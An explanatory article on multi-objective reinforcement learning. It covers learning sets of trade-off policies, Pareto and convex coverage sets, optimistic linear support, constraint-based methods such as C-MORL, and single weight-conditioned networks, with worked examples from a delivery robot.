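# Learning a set of trade-off policies so that people choose the trade-off after training

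## What does it mean to choose the trade-off after training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, such as a robot or a power station controller, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to increase the total reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several rewards, one for each thing people care about. A delivery robot might earn one reward for delivering parcels and another for avoiding accidents. Increasing one reward often reduces the other, so someone has to choose a balance. A designer can do this before training by merging the rewards into a single score. Alternatively, the designer can train a range of behaviours, each best for a different balance, and let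 a person pick one when the system goes into use.

### From one reward to several

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the system can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that settles what the system does in each state, and its value is the total reward that it earns on average:

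V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, and E is the average over all random outcomes. Since values are single numbers, any two policies can be ranked, so "the best policy" has a clear meaning. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) starts from a classical theorem that some best policy always takes one fixed action in each state, and so needs neither randomness nor a memory of the past.

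A multi-objective Markov decision process is the same as this model, except that each step yields a list of rewards, one per objective. A policy then has a value vector, which lists its expected total reward on each objective. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) used three objectives for a simulated heavy truck on a three-lane motorway. The safety reward was the revenue for reaching the destination minus the cost of any collision. The other two were the driver's pay and the energy bill, both counted as losses.

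Comparing value vectors entry by entry does not always show which is better, for example when one way of driving is safer and another is quicker. Ranking them then requires a scalarisation, which is any rule that turns a value vector into one number. The usual choice is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, where the weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and determine how much each objective counts.

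If a designer already has the weights and a weighted sum is the right rule, there is little to gain from keeping the rewards separate. Weighting each reward as it arrives and adding the results gives the same total as adding up each reward separately and weighting the sums afterwards, so the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single reward. Roijers and colleagues accept this, and argue for separate objectives when the weights are missing, may change or are hard to state, or when no weighted sum matches what people want.

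### Fixing the weights first

Usually, an engineer chooses the weights before training. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The engineer assigns a large penalty to floods, a reward to power and a smaller penalty to missed irrigation, trains the system, checks its behaviour, then adjusts the numbers and retrains until the behaviour looks acceptable. In each round, the engineer sees only one of the possible policies. The effect of changing the numbers is also hard to predict, since doubling the reward for power may not double the power produced. And the engineer ends up making a decision that should belong to the government or the people who live around the lake.

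Hayes and colleagues give an example of how training on a single reward can miss better policies. Engineers trained a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly, on one reward that covered the two aims implicitly. The results were acceptable, but a later study tried several scalarisations with different settings and found better policies.

A single score also hides the reasons for a decision. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase and its owner asks why it did not swerve. With one reward, the only available answer is that swerving had a value lower by 3.451. With separate objectives, the answer might be that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can dispute that estimate, or accept it and reply that a gentle bump to the dog would have mattered less than the vase. With a single score,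 the owner cannot tell whether to object to the robot's prediction or to its priorities.

In the truck study, Pathare and colleagues trained one network that takes the reward weights as an input, then ran it with 500 evenly spaced weight vectors without retraining it. Earlier work on the same kind of truck had used a single reward whose weights engineers had to tune by hand. The network's best policies also cost less per metre than the hand-tuned truck had in a similar setting, though both results come from simulated motorways.

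### Learning, selection and execution

Roijers and colleagues divide the process into three phases. In the learning phase, an algorithm produces a set of policies and their value vectors before anyone has supplied weights (the next section explains how). In the selection phase, a person or body, called the selector, picks one policy from the set. In the execution phase, that policy runs.

A policy can be selected by calculation. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that should keep both journey times and pollution low, where the operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily. Computing a new plan every morning may be infeasible. The operator can instead compute a set of plans in advance, which takes longer than computing one plan, and then use each day's price to choose among them.

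People often cannot say how much of one objective they would give up for another. If a new train line would speed up the system but spoil a fine view, a committee may have no agreed figure for what the view is worth, and its members may want different things. Roijers and colleagues call this the decision-support scenario. The committee looks at the available policies and their value vectors and chooses one, and explicit weights may never exist. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give the example of a seriously ill patient who must balance the chance of a cure against side effects. Few patients could write down a formula for that in advance, but many could choose between treatments if they saw the likely results of each.

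A well-known objection to learning a set of policies comes from the reward hypothesis, which Roijers and colleagues attribute to the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. It holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If so, the committee could put a price on the view, say from the fall in nearby house prices, and train on one number. Roijers and colleagues concede that this is often possible in principle, but reply that it forces people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. The dispute is therefore more about when people can supply a single score than about whether one could exist.

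When preferences change, the selector can return to the selection phase and choose again without new training. Changing the objectives does require new training. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, a city trains traffic control with pollution as a single objective, and a map of the results then shows high levels around a school. No choice of weights can prioritize the school, because the rewards didn't measure pollution there separately. The city has to split the pollution objective in two and train again.

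### A delivery robot with five policies

Rădulescu and colleagues work out what the learning phase should produce from how a policy will be selected afterwards. The set of learned policies should contain at least one that is best under each scalarisation the selector might apply, whether explicitly or just by preferring one option. Such a set is called a coverage set, and its contents depend on which scalarisations one allows for.

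Suppose a delivery robot has two objectives, task (how much it delivers) and safety, and only five policies are available. Let w be the weight on task and 1 − w the weight on safety.

| Policy | Task | Safety | Weighted sum | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 + 9w | w is above 5/7 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 6 + 2w | w is between 4/11 and 5/7 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 7 − 3w | never |
| D | 3 | 7 | 7 − 4w | never |
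| E | 1 | 10 | 10 − 9w | w is below 4/11 |

Nobody who cares about these two objectives has a reason to run D, because C is just as safe and delivers more. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so C dominates D. No policy in the table dominates A, B, C or E, because switching from any of them to another policy makes at least one objective worse. Their four value vectors make up the Pareto front, and {A, B, C, E} is a Pareto coverage set, a set of policies that achieves every value vector on the front. Discarding D assumes only that more of one objective is better when the other is unchanged.

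A selector who uses a weighted sum needs fewer policies. E and B tie when 10 − 9w = 6 + 2w, so w = 4/11, or about 0.36. B and A tie when 6 + 2w = 1 + 9w, so w = 5/7, or about 0.71. C is never the best choice, because it beats B only when w is below 1/5 and beats E only when w is above 1/2. So {A, B, E} is a convex coverage set, a set that contains a best policy for every weighted sum.

For this robot, any weight between 0.37 and 0.71 selects B, but raising the weight from 0.71 to 0.72 cuts safety from 6 to 1. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) describes the same tendency in practice, where methods that rely on weighted sums concentrate on the corner points of the front and leave the stretches between them thinly covered.

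Some reasonable people would still pick C. For example, a town might require a safety score of at least 7 and then want as many deliveries as possible. It would choose C from the five policies, because C makes 4 deliveries and E makes only 1. No weights reproduce this rule, because it is not a weighted sum. A learning phase that keeps only the convex coverage set would therefore discard the town's first choice.

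### Mixing policies

The town may have a way round this. Before each delivery, let the robot pick B with probability 3/7 and E with probability 4/7, and follow that policy to the end of the run. Average scores then mix in the same proportions:

- task: 3/7 × 8 + 4/7 × 1 = 4
- safety: 3/7 × 6 + 4/7 × 10 = 58/7, or about 8.29

On average, the mixture delivers as much as C and is safer, so it dominates C. Any probability of B from 3/7 to 3/4 gives a mixture that dominates C. On a chart of task against safety, C lies below the straight line from B to E, and mixing the two can reach every point on that line.

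Roijers and colleagues set out the proof that, when random choice is allowed, mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set are enough to reach the whole Pareto front. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) defines the convex hull as the set of policies that no mixture of others dominates. The larger Pareto coverage set is therefore necessary only if the scalarisation may be something other than a weighted sum and random choice is not allowed.

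Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small problem, Space Traders, in which a ship delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment. Each leg can go by a direct route, an indirect route or a teleporter, which makes nine policies. Going out directly and returning indirectly succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average, but no weighted sum selects it. A mixture of two other policies, with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, does better on both measures, succeeding 90.25% of the time and taking 13.225 units, but Vamplew and colleagues warn that policies whose results vary this much from run to run may not suit every problem.

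C still matters to a selector whose preferences no weighted sum captures, if that selector judges single runs or cannot accept random mixing. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between judging averages and judging runs with a firm that processes large numbers of videos a day and a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The firm cares about average speed and power use, while the patient gets only one outcome, whatever the average over other patients. The two ways of judging always agree for weighted sums. They can disagree for other rules, and in the town's case they disagree strongly. Suppose that every run yields exactly the scores in the table, and that the town counts a run's deliveries if its safety reaches 7 and counts nothing otherwise. A mixture of B and E that uses B with probability 3/4 has average scores of (6.25, 7),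 so it passes the safety test on averages and beats C by 6.25 to 4. Judged run by run, the B runs count 0 because their safety is below 7, and the E runs count 1 each, so the mixture averages 0.25 against 4 for C.

The objection to randomness comes up most often in medicine. Roijers and colleagues think that flipping a coin to determine a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, and Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) argues that medical decisions have to be interpretable, which calls for fixed protocols. A policy with memory can sometimes avoid randomness. For example, a robot that ran B three times and E four times in every seven deliveries would reach the same averages on a fixed schedule. That would satisfy a town that dislikes chance but is content with averages, though it would not help a customer who wanted a safety score of 7 and whose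 parcel was delivered using B.

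## How can a full set of trade-off policies be learned?

The delivery robot had only five policies, so a table could list them all, but real problems have far too many for that. A system with 20 states and 4 actions in each has 4²⁰, or more than a trillion, policies that assign one fixed action to each state. A learning algorithm has to find the useful ones without evaluating the rest. Outer-loop methods repeatedly run an ordinary single-reward algorithm with different reward weights and collect the resulting policies. Inner-loop methods run once, but keep a set of value vectors wherever an ordinary algorithm would keep a single number.

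### Choosing which weights to solve

The simplest outer loop trains one policy for each of many evenly spaced weights. With the robot, training at w = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 takes eleven runs and finds three different policies: E four times, B four times and A three times. This method would miss a policy that is best only between two neighbouring weights. Roijers and colleagues describe a version that reduces training by starting each run from the policy learned for the most similar earlier weights, but they say that learning a good set still tends to take a lot of experience.

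Optimistic linear support uses the results so far to choose which weights to train at next. It starts with w = 0 and w = 1, which give policies E and A. Those two policies tie at 5.5 when w = 0.5, so the algorithm trains there and finds B, which scores 7. B's score equals E's at w = 4/11 and A's at w = 5/7, so the algorithm then trains at both of those weights.

| Run | Weight on task | Best stored score before the run | Score after the run | New policy |
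|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 10 | E |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | A |
| 3 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 7 | B |
| 4 | 4/11 | 6.73 | 6.73 | none |
| 5 | 5/7 | 7.43 | 7.43 | none |

The last two runs improve nothing, so the search stops with {A, B, E}, the robot's convex coverage set.

Checking only the crossing points and the extremes is enough because each policy's weighted sum is a straight line in w. The best stored score is the highest of the stored lines, so it follows one straight line between neighbouring crossing points. The best achievable score is the highest of the lines for all possible policies, so its graph can only bend upwards. The gap between the two scores is therefore widest at one end of each interval. If there is no gap at any crossing point or at the extremes, there is no gap anywhere.

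Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, call these points corner weights and cite a theorem by Roijers that extends the result to any number of objectives. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) proves the related result that the weights for which a given solution is best form a convex region, and that solving the weighted sum only at the corners of these regions misses nothing.

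The algorithm is called "optimistic" because it ranks the corner weights by the largest gain still possible at each one. After the first two runs, the only known limit is that no policy scores above 10 on either objective. A policy scoring (10, 10) would fit those results and would be worth 10 at w = 0.5, which is 4.5 more than the best stored policy. Run 3 then shows that no policy's two scores add up to more than 14. A policy scoring (4, 10) would still fit, and at w = 4/11 it would be worth 7.82 against the stored 6.73. At w = 5/7 the best remaining possibility is (10, 4), worth 8.29 against 7.43. The possible gain is larger at 4/11, so the algorithm tries that weight next. If training stopped after run 3, the best of the three stored policies at each weight would be within 1.09 of the best possible score.

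All of this assumes that each run finds the best policy for its weights. Reinforcement learning with neural networks rarely guarantees this, and a run that falls short can make a corner look finished when a better policy could still be found there.

### Keeping a set of vectors in every state

Value iteration, a standard algorithm for problems with one reward, stores the expected total reward from taking each action in each state and then acting as well as possible. It updates this number by adding the immediate reward to the discounted best value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) replaced the number with a set of value vectors, in an algorithm that became known as convex hull value iteration. For each possible next state, the algorithm pools the sets of all the actions available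 there and deletes every vector that is not best for any weights. It then combines the sets across the possible next states, discounts them and adds the immediate reward vector. Once the sets stop changing, one run has covered every weighting. To act on particular weights, the system takes the action whose set contains the vector with the highest weighted sum.

The combining step can take a lot of computation. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two states, and each state has the vectors (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10). The system can follow a different vector in each state, which makes nine combinations to average. Convex hull value iteration needs to keep only the original three, because for any weights one of them is at least as good as every other average. An algorithm that computes the whole Pareto front must also keep (8, 3) and (3, 8), because no other average dominates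 them. If another chance step leads to two such states, the Pareto set grows from five vectors to nine, and one more step makes it seventeen. The number nearly doubles each time, even with only two objectives.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) introduced Pareto Q-learning, which learns such Pareto sets from experience. Ordinary Q-learning moves a stored number a little towards each new result. With sets, it is unclear which old vector each new one should update. Pareto Q-learning avoids this problem by storing the average immediate reward separately from the set of vectors that describe future rewards, and adding the immediate reward to each vector only when it needs the totals.

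To follow a chosen vector, the system has to keep track of which vector to aim for in each next state. If the selector picks (8, 3) in the example above, the system has to aim for (10, 0) in one of the next states and (6, 6) in the other. If it chose afresh in each state, it might aim for (0, 10) in one and (10, 0) in the other, and end up with (5, 5), which (6, 6) dominates.

Practical versions limit the size of the sets. Roijers and colleagues describe one method that picks a stored vector at random and deletes all others within a fixed distance of it, and another that drops vectors that add little to the set. A more principled option is an approximate Pareto front, which only needs to contain, for each achievable vector, a stored vector within some tolerance ε of it on every objective. All these methods remove some of the selector's choices, but the lost choices are close to ones that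 remain.

### Reusing old policies for new weights

Outer-loop methods can save work by combining policies they already have. Generalised policy improvement does this by looking one action ahead. For each action and each stored policy, it takes the value vector of doing that action now and following that policy afterwards, and applies the new weights. It then picks the action with the highest result:

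π(s; w) = the action a that maximises, over all stored policies i, w · qᵢ(s, a)

Here qᵢ(s, a) is the value vector of taking action a in state s and then following policy i.

Suppose the robot's run has two legs, and it can drive each one fast or carefully. Driving fast on both gives A's scores, fast then careful gives B's, careful then fast gives C's, and careful on both gives E's. D is a worse version of C and isn't used here. The algorithm has trained only "always fast" and "always careful", and the new weight is w = 0.5.

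| First leg | Then always fast | Then always careful |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 1), worth 5.5 | (8, 6), worth 7 |
| Careful | (4, 7), worth 5.5 | (1, 10), worth 5.5 |

The best entry is 7, so the robot drives the first leg fast. On the second leg it repeats the comparison and drives carefully. It has followed policy B without being trained for B's weights.

The new policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as every stored policy for the given weights. It may not be the best possible policy, because the calculation changes one decision at a time and assumes that a stored policy will make all later decisions. If a better policy requires two unusual moves in a row, and no stored policy makes the second, the first may look like a mistake.

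Alegre and colleagues use the same calculation to decide where to train. At each corner weight they subtract the best stored score from the score of the combined policy, and they train at the corner with the largest difference. At w = 0.5 that difference is 7 − 5.5 = 1.5. Optimistic linear support gave the same corner a possible gain of 4.5, but the gain of 1.5 is guaranteed. A corner with no guaranteed gain can still have a better policy that hasn't been found, so the algorithm visits every corner before it stops and uses the guaranteed gains only to set the order.

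Alegre and colleagues prove that their method finds a convex coverage set in a finite number of steps if each training run finds the best policy for its weights. They also prove that the set's error is bounded if the runs fall short of the best policies. The set provably never gets worse during training, which matters if time or money runs out early. A second version learns a model of the environment and trains on simulated experience, so it needs fewer trials on the real system.

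### Scoring a set

Researchers need some way to compare two sets of policies when nobody has said which weights matter. Two scores are common.

Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible results the set dominates. One picks a reference point that is worse than every policy and takes the volume between it and the front. With the reference point (0, 0), each of the robot's policies covers a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the area they cover together. Slicing that area by safety score gives:

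- safety 0 to 1, where A reaches furthest: 1 × 10 = 10
- safety 1 to 6, where B does: 5 × 8 = 40
- safety 6 to 7, where C does: 1 × 4 = 4
- safety 7 to 10, where only E is left: 3 × 1 = 3

The total is 57. Without C it would be 54, and D adds nothing.

Expected utility is the average score that a selector would get by always picking the best policy in the set for their weights. It requires an assumption about which weights are likely. If w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the robot's set scores

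∫₀^(4/11) (10 − 9w) dw + ∫_(4/11)^(5/7) (6 + 2w) dw + ∫_(5/7)^1 (1 + 9w) dw ≈ 3.04 + 2.48 + 2.49 ≈ 8.01

C adds nothing to this score, because no weighted sum selects it. A policy can also improve one score much more than the other. Adding B to the set {A, E} raises hypervolume from 19 to 54 but expected utility only from 7.75 to 8.01, because A and E already serve selectors with strong preferences well.

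Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. With (0, 0), the area that only E covers is 3. Moving the reference point to (−10, 0) raises that area to 33, although the policies are unchanged. Neither score measures whether a system's behaviour shifts as intended when someone changes the weights.

### Filling gaps with constraints

A constraint can find C, which a weighted sum cannot. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces C-MORL, a method based on this idea. C-MORL first trains a few policies in parallel, each for fixed weights, then uses a measure called crowd distance to find thinly covered parts of the front. Crowd distance takes the gap between a policy's two neighbours on each objective, divides it by that objective's full range, and adds up the results. On the robot's front, B scores 6/9 + 6/9 =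 1.33 and C scores 7/9 + 4/9 = 1.22, so there is slightly more room around B.

C-MORL takes the policies whose results are farthest from their neighbours' and trains each one further, maximising one objective at a time while keeping each of the others above a floor. For example, an exact search that started from E and maximised deliveries with a safety score of at least 7 would find C. In practice the floor is a fixed share of the previous policy's result, and 90% worked best in a test on a simulated four-legged robot. Liu and colleagues prove that a stricter floor ensures a Pareto-optimal result, but they don't use it because it would rule out some useful policies and require them to re-evaluate the stored policies at every step.

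When a user supplies weights, C-MORL returns the stored policy with the highest weighted sum. It would therefore never return C, even though it would store it. The town from the earlier example, which wants a safety score of at least 7, would have to look through the stored policies itself.

Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on ten benchmarks, including simulated walking robots and the heating of buildings. C-MORL had the highest hypervolume on all ten and the highest expected utility on nine, although some of the margins were tiny. On the tenth, a mining task with four objectives, Alegre and colleagues' method had an expected utility of 0.229 against C-MORL's 0.212. On a heating task with nine objectives, three of the five competing methods, including Alegre and colleagues', did not finish within the 100-hour limit. The two that finished use a single network that takes the weights as an input,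 and the better of them came within about 1% of C-MORL's expected utility.

On a simulated hopping robot with a total of 1.5 million training steps, starting with six policies worked slightly better than starting with three, and starting with eleven worked worse than either because each policy got less training. Doubling the training steps for six policies raised hypervolume and expected utility about as much as going from eleven policies to six had.

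The running time of C-MORL grows in proportion to the number of objectives, while an earlier evolutionary method solves a selection problem whose running time grows exponentially with that number. This comparison slightly overstates C-MORL's advantage, because it counts training runs for C-MORL but calculation steps for the other method. It also assumes that C-MORL extends a fixed number of policies, and the same number of policies covers the Pareto front much more thinly when there are more objectives.

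Later work has tried to avoid keeping a large group of policies in training. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) repeatedly makes small changes to a policy that improve all objectives at once, until no such change is left. A policy at that point is called Pareto-stationary. Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-stationary, but a Pareto-stationary policy may not be Pareto-optimal, because a larger change might still improve every objective.

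### More objectives

Most benchmarks have two to four objectives, according to *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Sung, 2025). Real problems can have many more. Park and Sung mention a jet engine controller with eight, and Hayes and colleagues cite a study of tank purchasing that considered seventeen.

The work of covering a grid of weights grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of 0.1, the grid has 11 points for two objectives, 66 for three, 286 for four, 43,758 for nine and about 3.3 million for sixteen. Using corner weights avoids the grid, but the number of policies needed to cover the front can still grow very quickly.

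Park and Sung's answer is to merge objectives before learning. Many objectives move together, so a small number of combined rewards may carry most of the information. Their method learns a formula that turns K rewards into a smaller number m, while the system is still training:

f(r) = A r + b

Here r is the list of original rewards, A is a table of m rows and K columns, and b is a list of constants. If every entry of A is positive, any policy that is best for some weighting of the combined rewards is Pareto-optimal for the original ones, because a weighted sum of the combined rewards is also a weighted sum of the original rewards, with every weight above zero. A policy that dominated the chosen one would have a higher sum, so the chosen one would not be the best. Standard compression methods, such as principal component analysis, allow negative entries, which can reward a system for doing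 worse on an objective. Park and Sung report that their method clearly beat existing ones in tests that included an environment with sixteen objectives.

The theorem guarantees that no policy in the reduced set is wasteful, but the set may leave out policies that people want. If the formula merges noise and pollution into one reward, the selector can't trade one against the other. Either a person or the algorithm has to decide that this loss is acceptable, which removes some of the choice that the set was supposed to give people.

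### How much experience is enough

Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, studied how much training data is needed when the weights aren't known in advance, a setting they call preference-free exploration. They give the example of a self-driving car whose developers cannot know what each future passenger will prefer. In the exploration phase, the system gathers experience without any weights. In the planning phase, it must use only that experience to produce a nearly best policy for whatever weights it is given.

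Wu and colleagues' algorithm sets the weights on all objectives to zero during exploration, so the system's only reward is a bonus for trying actions it has rarely tried in a given state. This spreads its experience across the whole problem. They proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives or the number of states, whichever is smaller.

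Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, found that the cost can be much lower when the learner has a simulator that can start from any state and action. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective length of the task, and ε the error that the user will accept. With one weighting known in advance, the number of simulated steps needed is roughly S·A·H³/ε². To serve every weighting of n objectives, Wang proves that one needs about

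(S·A·H³/ε²) × min(S, 1 + ln n)

again ignoring some logarithmic factors. The extra factor is about 1.7 for two objectives, 3.8 for sixteen and 7.9 for a thousand. Earlier bounds for this setting grew in proportion to n. The saving comes from the fact that similar weights have similar best scores, so the same data can serve many of them. Wang also reports that a lemma behind Wu and colleagues' lower bound fails as stated. Their algorithm still works as they proved, but that argument no longer shows that such a high cost is unavoidable.

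The result is more encouraging about data than about computing time, which Wang does not count. It covers only problems with a finite list of states, known rewards and objectives combined as weighted sums. Its guarantees don't extend to a neural network controlling a robot from camera images.

The cap at S reflects the data needed to prepare for any reward, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. In the traffic example from Hayes and colleagues, the city had to retrain after it noticed the pollution around a school. If its data had been good enough for every possible reward, it could have added the school as a new objective and planned again without collecting more data, as long as the recorded states and actions were detailed enough to show pollution there.

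Preference-free exploration can also go beyond weighted sums. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) applies it to the Tchebycheff scalarisation, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Suppose the ideal for the robot is (10, 10), with a weight of 1/3 on task and 2/3 on safety. C falls short by 6 on task and 3 on safety, so both weighted shortfalls are 2. The largest weighted shortfall is 2.33 for D, 2.67 for B, 3 for E and 6 for A, so C is the best choice. The algorithm explores once and can then plan for any such weights without further experience, so a selector can reach C, which no weighted sum would make optimal.

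## How does one network learn to follow any weighting?

The methods described so far produce a collection of policies, and the weights determine which one runs. A preference-conditioned policy is instead a single neural network that takes the weights as input along with the state, so it acts differently when the selector changes the weights. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) report in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that one such network beat collections of 200 networks when experience was limited, with up to 99% fewer adjustable numbers to store. Because every trade-off shares those numbers, however, training for one weighting can spoil the behaviour learned for another.

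### Conditioned networks and envelope Q-learning

In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) wanted a system that could adapt to weights that change while it learns. If fuel becomes more expensive, for example, a faster route may no longer be worth the extra fuel. They built on deep Q-learning, in which a neural network predicts the total reward that follows each action. Their conditioned network also takes the weights w as input and predicts a value vector Q(s, a, w) for each action a in state s. The system then takes the action whose value vector has the highest weighted sum.

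To train the network, the algorithm compares each prediction with a target, which is the reward vector just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state s′:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w), where a\* is the action that maximises w · Q(s′, a, w)

If the algorithm trained only on the current weights, the network could forget what it had learned for earlier ones. Abels and colleagues therefore train on every recorded step twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from those seen before. This is possible because the rewards are recorded separately and can be combined using any weights. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) likens this to hindsight experience replay, which reuses old experience as if the system had been pursuing a different goal.

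The stored experience can also be too one-sided. After a long spell of cheap fuel, it mostly contains fast, wasteful trips, so the network learns little from it about economical driving. Abels and colleagues therefore keep a second store of complete trips whose total rewards differ widely, chosen with a crowding measure like the one C-MORL later used to find gaps in the front. They tested the system on Minecart, a simulation in which a cart learns from images to mine and sell two ores while saving fuel. Of the methods they compared, only the conditioned network both adapted quickly to rare, sudden changes of weights and learned the best policies when the weights changed regularly.

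Yang, Sun and Narasimhan introduced envelope Q-learning in 2019. It changes the target so that the network can learn from its own answers to other weights:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* maximise w · Q(s′, a, w′) over all actions a and all weights w′

Envelope Q-learning still scores every candidate with the selector's weights w, and uses the other weights w′ only to generate candidates. Suppose the delivery robot has driven its first leg fast and the weight on task is 0.5. At that weight, the half-trained network still drives the second leg fast, which gives (10, 1) over the whole run, worth 5.5. At a weight of 0.4, it has already learned to drive the second leg carefully, which gives (8, 6), worth 7 when scored at 0.5. Envelope Q-learning therefore trains the first decision towards (8, 6), while the conditioned network would train it towards (10, 1).

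This resembles generalised policy improvement, except that the candidates come from one network instead of a list of stored policies. The algorithm tries a random sample of weights because it can't try them all. Trying more candidates also makes the algorithm more likely to pick one that looks good only because the network overestimated it.

### Weight-conditioned PPO

Most of the 2026 work on robots and vehicles uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and limits how far each update can move them. PPO trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to predict the total reward that will follow. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of PPO that follows weights.

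At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws a weight vector w at random and usually keeps it until the episode ends. The actor π(a | s, w) receives the state and the weights and gives a probability for each action. The critic V(s, w) receives the same inputs and predicts the total future reward for each objective. These totals are unweighted, but the critic still needs w because it affects how the actor behaves and therefore which rewards follow.

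After collecting a batch of experience, the algorithm works out each action's advantage on each objective, meaning how much better the results were than the critic expected. For objective i at step t, the one-step surprise is

δᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) + γVᵢ(s(t+1), w) − Vᵢ(s(t), w)

and the advantage adds up later surprises with shrinking importance:

Aᵢ(t) = δᵢ(t) + γλ δᵢ(t+1) + (γλ)² δᵢ(t+2) + …

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on observed rewards instead of the critic's predictions. The algorithm then combines the advantages with the same weights that the actor received:

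Aʷ = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

Finally, it updates the actor to increase

L = E[min(ρAʷ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aʷ)]

where ρ is the new probability of the action divided by its probability when the system took it, and clip forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With the common choice ε = 0.2, the actor gains nothing from making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely in one round. The critic learns by reducing the squared error of its prediction for each objective.

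Suppose driving fast at some point has an advantage of +2 on task and −3 on safety. If the weights are 0.7 on task and 0.3 on safety, the combined advantage is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, and the update makes driving fast more likely. If both weights are 0.5, the combined advantage is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the update makes it less likely. One network can learn both responses because it takes the weights as input.

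### Weights the network has never seen

If the algorithm draws weights from a continuous range, the network almost never trains on exactly the same weights twice. It can still learn because similar weights tend to require similar behaviour. In Minecart, for example, the whole range of weights divides into seven regions, each with a single best policy. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that the best policies for two similar weightings often share much of their structure, so training them separately would mean learning the same skills twice. A neural network's output also usually changes gradually with its input, so what it learns at one weighting carries over to similar ones.

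When the score is a weighted sum, small errors in the weights lower it only slightly. The delivery robot should switch from policy B to policy A when the weight on task passes 0.71. If the network still behaved like B at 0.75, it would score 7.5 instead of 7.75. But B has a safety score of 6 and A has 1, so a network can score nearly as well as possible while behaving very differently from the best policy for the given weights.

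None of this guarantees that the trained network's behaviour will vary regularly with the weights. Kubo and colleagues note that earlier single-network methods typically assume this without checking it.

### Conflicts between objectives

In tests on simulated robots, Ambadkar and colleagues found that different objectives pulled the network's parameters in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. Adding up the weighted advantages before the update cancelled 60% to 65% of their total size. They argue that this wastes information, and they apply the weights later, after clipping each objective separately:

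L = Σᵢ wᵢ E[min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)]

Some cancellation is correct. If an action's benefit to one objective equals its harm to another at the selector's weights, there is no reason to change its probability. The two formulas give the same result whenever ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, because clipping has no effect in that range.

They differ outside that range. For example, advantages of +2 for the task and −3 for safety cancel under weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the action has become 1.3 times as likely, the task term has reached its limit and no longer raises the probability, but the safety term still lowers it. If the action has become 0.7 times as likely, the safety term has reached its limit and the task term raises the probability. Late weighting therefore keeps an action near its old probability when the objectives disagree about it.

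Ambadkar and colleagues also put each objective's advantages on a common scale, which keeps an objective with large numbers from dominating the others. This changes what the weights mean. If safety advantages are typically ten times as large as task advantages, equal weights on the rescaled numbers act like weights of about 0.09 on safety and 0.91 on task in the original units.

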